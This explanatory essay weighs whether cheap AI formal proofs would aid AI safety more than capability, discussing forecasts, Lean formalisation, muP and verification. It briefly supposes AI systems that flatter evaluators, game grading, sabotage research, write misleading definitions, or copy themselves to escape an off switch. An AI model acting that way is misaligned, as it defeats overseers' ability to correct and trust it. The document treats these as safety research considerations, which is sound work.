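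The famous theorems don't contradict this, because they are about different objects. The Riemann hypothesis is about numbers, and people had defined all its terms long before anyone built a neural network. In 2026, AI systems did better on problems of this kind, which have short, exact statements and a rich body of relevant theory, than at inventing training methods or writing original research papers, which reverses the usual ranking. A model could prove a theorem that experts had failed to prove for decades, but an agent with a week and a large budget could not write an acceptable paper about AI.

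The ranking also reverses when a program must be right on every input, as with encryption. Testing can't establish this, since an attacker can look for the one input that nobody tried. A test suite takes less work than a proof, but it checks only some of the inputs. AlphaProof Code proved a real library correct on every input in a month, and the agents that speed up Lean programs routinely prove this for single functions.

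Metz, who covers AI for The New York Times, reports that OpenAI's technology solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week. But he also notes that training AI to verify code is considerably harder, because someone has to specify how each application should behave, and people will use it in ways its designers did not expect. A trained network is even harder to verify, because nobody wrote its parameters and a prover has no design to start from.

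## Whether cheap proofs help safety more than they help capability

By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous theorems but could not carry out a whole research project alone. Some people who work on AI safety had predicted that AI would develop these abilities in this order. They thought that if proofs became easy to produce while AI development still depended on human researchers, those researchers could use the proofs to make later systems safe.

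In December 2024, *Theoretical Alignment’s Second Chance*, written by an undergraduate, predicted that AI would master formal proof before long-term planning, because a proof checker accepts or rejects every proof and so provides an unusually clean training signal. Posing good questions would then matter more than answering them. In 2025, Jacob Hilton of ARC predicted a similar gap in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. In May 2026, another supporter of this view added that making theoretical work easier would help safety more than capability (how much AI systems can do).

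Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. AI becomes good at proof before it can automate AI research.
2. The gap between the two lasts long enough to use.
3. People can state useful safety questions as mathematics.
4. The resulting theorems apply to real systems.
5. Safety gains more from the theorems than capability does.

The conclusion is that people who want safe AI should prepare for cheap proofs and spend heavily on using them. If each of the five premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

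### Proof before automated research

Hilton defined "vastly superhuman" mathematical AI as a system that can formally prove or disprove, in a couple of hours, any statement that a human mathematician could settle in about ten years. Hilton thought such a system could plausibly exist within four to eight years (2029 to 2033). Developers would need a way to generate varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language, neither of which looked very expensive.

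Hilton thinks most other work would lag because success is harder to check. For example, no program can quickly tell whether an AI system is managing a small business well. Revenue also suggested a lag. AI companies earned around 0.01% of world output in 2025, and even if that share grew tenfold every four years, it would reach only 1% by 2033.

Some readers doubted that skill at proof would stay separate from other skills. One suspected that the models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, had learned from checks of ordinary written proofs rather than formal ones. Similar checks might also work for programming and small experiments, which would speed up AI research. Hilton agreed about the Olympiad but expected formal proof to matter more beyond human level. The forecast also excluded, by design, the possibility that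 AI would speed up its own development.

The evidence supports part of this objection. Claude, which helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is a general model that also writes software. But models are not yet as good at research as they are at proof. Those that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested could not invent a competitive training method or write an acceptable paper. So the predicted order was right as of December 2026, although the predicted dates were less accurate.

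| Forecast | What it predicted | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Nearly superhuman Lean proofs within months | OpenAI's Astra formalised ten new results about a year and a half later |
| Hilton, 2025 | Vastly superhuman mathematics, plausibly between 2029 and 2033 | AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades, years ahead of this window |
| May 2026 | An AI system that beats nearly any expert on well-stated problems by March 2027 | Still open, but the autumn's proofs make it look likely |

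Nobody has shown that any system fully meets Hilton's definition. The Riemann hypothesis was far harder than the definition requires, but the definition also requires speed and reliability. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture took days, not hours, and companies rarely announce the problems their models fail to solve.

### How long the gap lasts

In May 2026, the gap between the arrival of expert-beating provers and that of a "superhuman AI researcher" looked comfortable. The supporter writing then cited a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in December 2028. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If expert-beating provers arrived by March 2027, safety researchers would have 21 months to use them before then.

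The group had already begun to change its forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR then estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

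All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. Their methods give different dates:

| Basis of the forecast | Superhuman AI researcher | Months after March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast cited in May 2026 | December 2028 | 21 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up staff | Mid-2028 | About 15 |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | 4 or 6 |
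| Full model, fitted to the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 | −1 |

In the last row, AI automates research between July and September 2027, before the date by which the May forecast expected cheap proofs. But the provers also arrived earlier than forecast. The Riemann hypothesis announcement came on 20 November 2026, which leaves eight to ten months before research is automated.

Other forecasters are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He advises against any plan that depends on the crucial events happening, or not happening, in 2027. A forecast that moved by more than a year within months only weakly supports any particular length of gap.

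Whether eight months is long enough depends on the project. DeepMind's team verified the core of Signal in four weeks, so a team with similar tools could complete several such projects in that time. A new theory of how training produces honest or deceptive models could take longer, because researchers do not yet know what to prove. Christiano expects to need 6 to 12 months just to find out whether ARC's approach is failing.

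ARC is preparing to use AI for as much of this work as it can. Its researchers already rely heavily on AI, and it is hiring an engineer to build better tools, make its use of AI more systematic and secure access to models and computing power. Christiano doubts that a laboratory could start such a project from scratch during a crisis. AI systems may produce conceptual work that only looks good, a large project is hard to split among many agents when only a few weeks remain, and people need time to understand an unfamiliar solution before they can trust it. On this view, the gap mainly helps groups that already have a precise research problem when it opens.

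Few groups had prepared by May 2026. A supporter writing that month cited a language model's estimate that four organisations doing related work had received $105–145 million in total investment. Safeguarded AI accounted for $79 million of that, more than half. The supporter thought skilled people and institutions were scarcer than money.

### The question bank that never existed

The December 2024 post, written by an undergraduate, estimated that the field had two to three months to prepare. It suggested that researchers agree on formal definitions for every quantity that safety theory uses, and that each of them write down 100 to 1,000 questions so that nobody would waste the first weeks after a powerful prover appeared.

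A reader asked what the question bank looked like, and the author replied that it did not exist because "the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet". The author had spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that nobody had formalised most of the necessary objects, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria. The author started a project to define them, but it quickly grew too large for one student, and the winter break ended.

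In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. With two players, strategies s₁ and s₂, and payoffs u₁ and u₂, the definition is

u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(s₁′, s₂) and u₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₂(s₁, s₂′) for every s₁′ and s₂′.

To state a theorem about a game in Lean, somebody must define what counts as a strategy. If a strategy is a single fixed move, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium, because whoever is losing or drawing could win by switching. The theorem "at every equilibrium of this game, both players are honest" would then be true, and Lean would accept a proof, but only because there are no equilibria to check. If strategies can be random, the game has an equilibrium in which each player picks each move a third of the time, so the theorem is no longer automatically true. Theorems about AI debate depend on equilibria, so a mistake like this could make a worthless result look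 like a safety guarantee.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) distinguishes writing a formal statement, which takes many choices about definitions, from proving it. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives a small example of how the statement can go wrong. Typing 3/2 without specifying the type of number gives whole-number division, so an AI system trying to formalise "3/2 = 1.5" can end up with the provable statement 3/2 = 1.

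AI now does much of the work that the student could not do. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes an AI-written Lean library covering probability, optimisation, matching markets, voting, auctions and related topics. An agent reads a research paper, formalises its definitions and theorems, and follows its proofs where possible, while people check that the statements are right. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes how an AI agent translated a probability textbook into Lean. Its introduction notes that many similar projects mainly test what AI models can do rather than build a library that others can reuse.

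A student who tried again in late 2026 would therefore have a much easier time with the language. This removes the practical obstacle to a question bank, but someone still has to decide what questions to put in it, which is harder.

### A shortage of problems worth solving

One critic of the May 2026 argument replied that there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with the arrival of advanced AI. The critic argued that reducing a scientific or philosophical question to a precise mathematical one is usually most of the work, which is also why few precise problems would excite economists or physicists if solved. The critic knew of no systematic way to make such reductions. Another reader had raised a similar point with Hilton, having gathered from mathematicians that new ideas are scarcer than proofs even in mathematics.

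A further reply to Hilton turned this into a practical test: how would people use such a machine if it already existed and cost $1 a question? They could not yet ask it about deception, or about how fast further training weakens a model's safety constraints, because nobody has defined the terms mathematically.

By contrast, "this server never carries out a command from somebody without permission" can be stated in terms of the server's code and access rules, and proving it would be immediately useful. This is one exception to the critic's claim, because secure software would limit what a misbehaving AI system could do, although it would not change the system's aims. The critic also conceded that finding a single pivotal problem that was both precise and solvable would be enough.

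The supporter replied that a theorem can be useful before anybody has found the right problem. Researchers often discover that a definition is wrong by working out what follows from it, which is much faster when proofs take little effort. Suppose a researcher defines an AI agent as safe to shut down if it never lowers the probability that its off switch works. The researcher could use a prover to check whether all activity by such an agent stops when people press the switch. The prover might produce a counterexample, an agent that leaves its own switch alone but first makes a copy of itself that has no switch. The researcher would then revise the definition to rule out copies and try again. If each round took an hour instead of a month, twelve rounds would take a day or two instead of a year.

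In a similar case from optimisation theory, *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* proved the opposite of what it was originally meant to show.

But a prover can find only the failures that the mathematical model allows. If nobody thought to include copies in the model of the off switch, the flawed definition would pass, and the researcher would have a valid proof and false confidence. A second critic therefore thought that alignment needed better concepts more than it needed guarantees, and that AI might become superhuman at settling stated problems without becoming good at inventing concepts. The supporter accepted that some questions are too vague to formalise at present, such as whether different starting points in moral reasoning lead to the same conclusions, but thought that others were close enough to being formalised for provers to help, such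 as how to split a network into parts with separate functions.

The reply therefore weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. When proofs take little effort, theorists learn sooner that an idea fails, but they still have to come up with the idea. How much this helps depends on how much of their time theorists spend deriving consequences, which nobody in the debate measured.

### Why some results are easier to judge

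Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, explained in a 2025 essay why some kinds of alignment research may be harder to automate than others. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train AI systems to do more of the good kind, or at least notice when a system fails. People judge different kinds of results in different ways.

| Kind of work | How people judge a result | Example |
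|---|---|---|
| Formal | They, or a program, check every step | A proof that a training algorithm converges |
| Experimental | They test its predictions in further experiments | A claim that some training method reduces flattery |
| Conceptual | They think about it and argue | A proposed definition of deception |

Experimental work is easiest to judge when the result is one number, such as the share of answers that flatter the user. Most science also involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth running or what its result means. People still have a good record of settling them, because a wrong interpretation eventually leads to a wrong prediction. In philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debates, neither proofs nor experiments settle the disputed questions, and experts go on disagreeing.

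Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow an argument in detail may still accept it from a colleague known to be careful and honest. People have much less reason to trust an AI system in this way, because it may flatter them, exploit weaknesses in how they grade its work or, in the worst case, sabotage the research.

A formal proof requires the least trust in its author, because Lean's kernel checks every proof in the same way. Carlsmith thinks that even an AI system secretly working against its developers might safely do formal or experimental work if the checks were strong enough. This reduced need for trust is a better reason to value easily produced proofs than their speed. But people must first settle the statement to be proved, including the conceptual work of choosing definitions, because a hostile system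 that wrote the definitions could prove something true but irrelevant.

Carlsmith treats formal methods as less central to alignment than experiments, and is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. That AI could then help with the conceptual problems, partly by running experiments to test which supervision methods work. If this is right, the shortage of good mathematical problems matters less, but so does making proofs easier to produce, because most early progress would come from experiments.

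ARC's research shows how a conceptual problem can become easier to judge. There is no agreed test for an explanation of why a network behaves as it does, but there is a numerical score for the task of estimating its average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC has built a public contest around this estimation task, and AI agents can work on it without anyone reading their reasoning. People still have to argue about whether a high score amounts to an explanation that would help with alignment.

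### From the theorem to the machine

Supporters value safety theorems because a proof can cover situations that nobody has tested, including more capable systems and the successors those systems might build. Testing gives less assurance in such cases, particularly if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from early failures. But a theorem applies to a new situation only if its assumptions hold there.

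One critic imagined a team that uses differential equations to prove that its training process will produce an AI that accepts correction. The equations describe training with infinitely small steps, but the real process takes finite ones. At a point where the path could go either way, the finite steps carry the network to the wrong side. The bowl with L = 4 shows the same error on a small scale. The parameter always slides to the bottom with infinitely small steps but moves further away with each step of size 0.6, so a valid proof about the first process would give a wrong prediction about the second.

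A defender of such theorems answered that this is a reason to choose assumptions carefully, not to give up on proof. Researchers can start with weak assumptions they know are true, test each theorem by experiment, and only then build on it. Even a theorem with inexact assumptions can be useful evidence. Another participant in that debate argued instead that if a plan allows only one attempt, people should try to arrange more attempts, because something unexpected will happen whatever they have proved.

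*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes what a formal safety proof leaves unproved. It treats safety as a claim that must hold in every one of infinitely many cases, such as "the program commits no violation at any step". A proof establishes the claim only if its logical system is free of contradictions, and Kurt Gödel proved that no such system that includes basic arithmetic can prove this about itself. Mathematicians accept the same risk in all their work, so it is a weak reason to distrust safety proofs in particular. The definition of a violation is a bigger concern, because the proof checker does not check that definition and what people need it to cover can change over time.

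The evidence for this premise is much stronger for ordinary software than for trained networks. The proofs about Signal apply to code that people use, while most of the new optimisation theorems don't cover neural networks.

Most of the theories that do describe real networks are not the kind a proof assistant would certify. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is emerging and will look like physics. They expect it to predict averages accurately instead of bounding the worst case, and to rest on approximations tested by experiment. One example is the scaling laws, which describe how loss falls regularly as developers add data, parameters and computing power. Developers use these laws to plan training runs, although nobody can yet derive the rate of improvement from first principles. A better prover would help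 with the mathematics of such a theory, but researchers would still have to train networks to learn which approximations are accurate.

### muP and the record of theory

Critics and supporters both appeal to the history of deep learning. One participant in the 2026 discussion said that theory had done little for its development over twenty-odd years, with one exception, muP. Simon and colleagues write that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. But they list several exceptions, including scaling laws, some newer optimisers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

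muP, short for Maximal Update Parameterization, is a rule for choosing the learning rate of a large network. The best learning rate normally changes as developers make a network wider, and they can't afford to train a very large model many times to find it. muP lets them find it on a small model and calculate the value for the large one.

The main idea needs only one node, which adds up C inputs after multiplying each by a parameter. C is the width. At the start of training the parameters are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and developers choose their scale so that the total is around 1 at any width. A training step is not random in this way. Adam changes each parameter by about η, and each change pushes the total in the same direction. If the inputs have size 1, the total therefore moves by about

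η × C.

With η = 0.0004, the change is about 0.1 at a width of 256. At a width of 4,096 it is about 1.6, which is more than the total, and training may become unstable. The network is 16 times wider, so muP divides the learning rate by 16, which brings the change back to 0.1.

Many published recipes for large language models use a version of muP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites one of the main papers about it. But Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that muP's assumptions fail soon after training begins. They measured how strongly the parameter updates align with the inputs, and divided that by how strongly the parameters themselves align with them. Under muP's assumptions, this ratio should be four times as large at a width of 4,096 as at 256. In their training runs it quickly fell to about 1 at every width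 they compared, so there was no difference between widths for muP to correct.

Learning rates still carry over from small models to large ones because of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth from training, and each step then changes the parameters by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If developers multiply λ by 16 when they divide η by 16, the fraction stays the same. Scaling λ this way cancels muP's correction for most of the run, and it works best in practice. If λ is unchanged, the fraction is a quarter as large in the wide network, and learning rates carry over poorly.

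Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP mainly makes the start of training gentler for large models, and that developers could largely replace it by raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research that found that muP helps mainly early in training, unless developers also adjust the weight decay.

muP, the standard example of useful theory, is a rule that works, but the assumptions in its derivation hold only briefly. A machine-checked proof of muP's scaling would not have revealed this, because the scaling does follow from the assumptions. Kosson and colleagues found the problem by measuring networks during training. muP also makes large models cheaper to train, which counts against the view that theory helps only safety.

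### Trial and error against getting it right every time

The main argument that proofs help safety more than capability is that a safeguard may have to work every time. A developer who wants a more capable model can try a hundred ideas without a theory and keep the one that works. But if a safeguard stops 99.9% of independent attacks, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A proof that covers every input is therefore more useful to the people who build the safeguard than to the developer.

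This describes encryption and access control well, and AI tools have already proved useful theorems there. Hilton also expected mathematical AI to help defenders more than most technologies do, because formal verification and cryptography would be among the fields that benefit most.

The contrast is weaker elsewhere, because much of today's safety research also advances by trial and error. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, tried many training methods and kept the best. Developers do not always get many attempts, and they adopted muP because the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat. People seem to turn to theory whenever a failure would have serious consequences, which can be true in capability research as well as in safety.

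The boundary between theory for safety and theory for capability is also unclear. Simon and colleagues hope that one theory of training will give developers faster convergence and better performance for the same budget, and give regulators and safety researchers a clearer description of what they are trying to control. A participant in the 2026 discussion argued that many ideas from alignment theory have no use for capability yet but may still turn out to have one. For example, a full understanding of which solutions training prefers could lead to an optimiser that reaches good ones sooner.

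Some safety researchers also object more generally to speeding up an AI skill on the grounds that alignment research needs it. AI research often needs the same skill, and a method that improves one kind of reasoning can spread to other uses. Asking a model to think step by step, for instance, seemed like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped inspire today's reasoning models. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that can't be hurried, such as negotiating an international agreement.

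This objection applies much more to building better provers than to using existing ones. Companies have strong reasons to build them whether or not safety researchers take part, as Hilton pointed out, so one more person on such a project changes little either way. Hilton judged the work only mildly preferable to other capability research and would not recommend it to most people with the right skills. Using an existing prover to verify a server or test a definition of deception adds little to what AI can do. However, companies can use the same provers to improve their training methods, and they often have stronger models than anyone outside, including the internal models behind several of the year's famous proofs. Safety researchers outside these companies may therefore have to wait longer for easy proofs than the people working on capability do.
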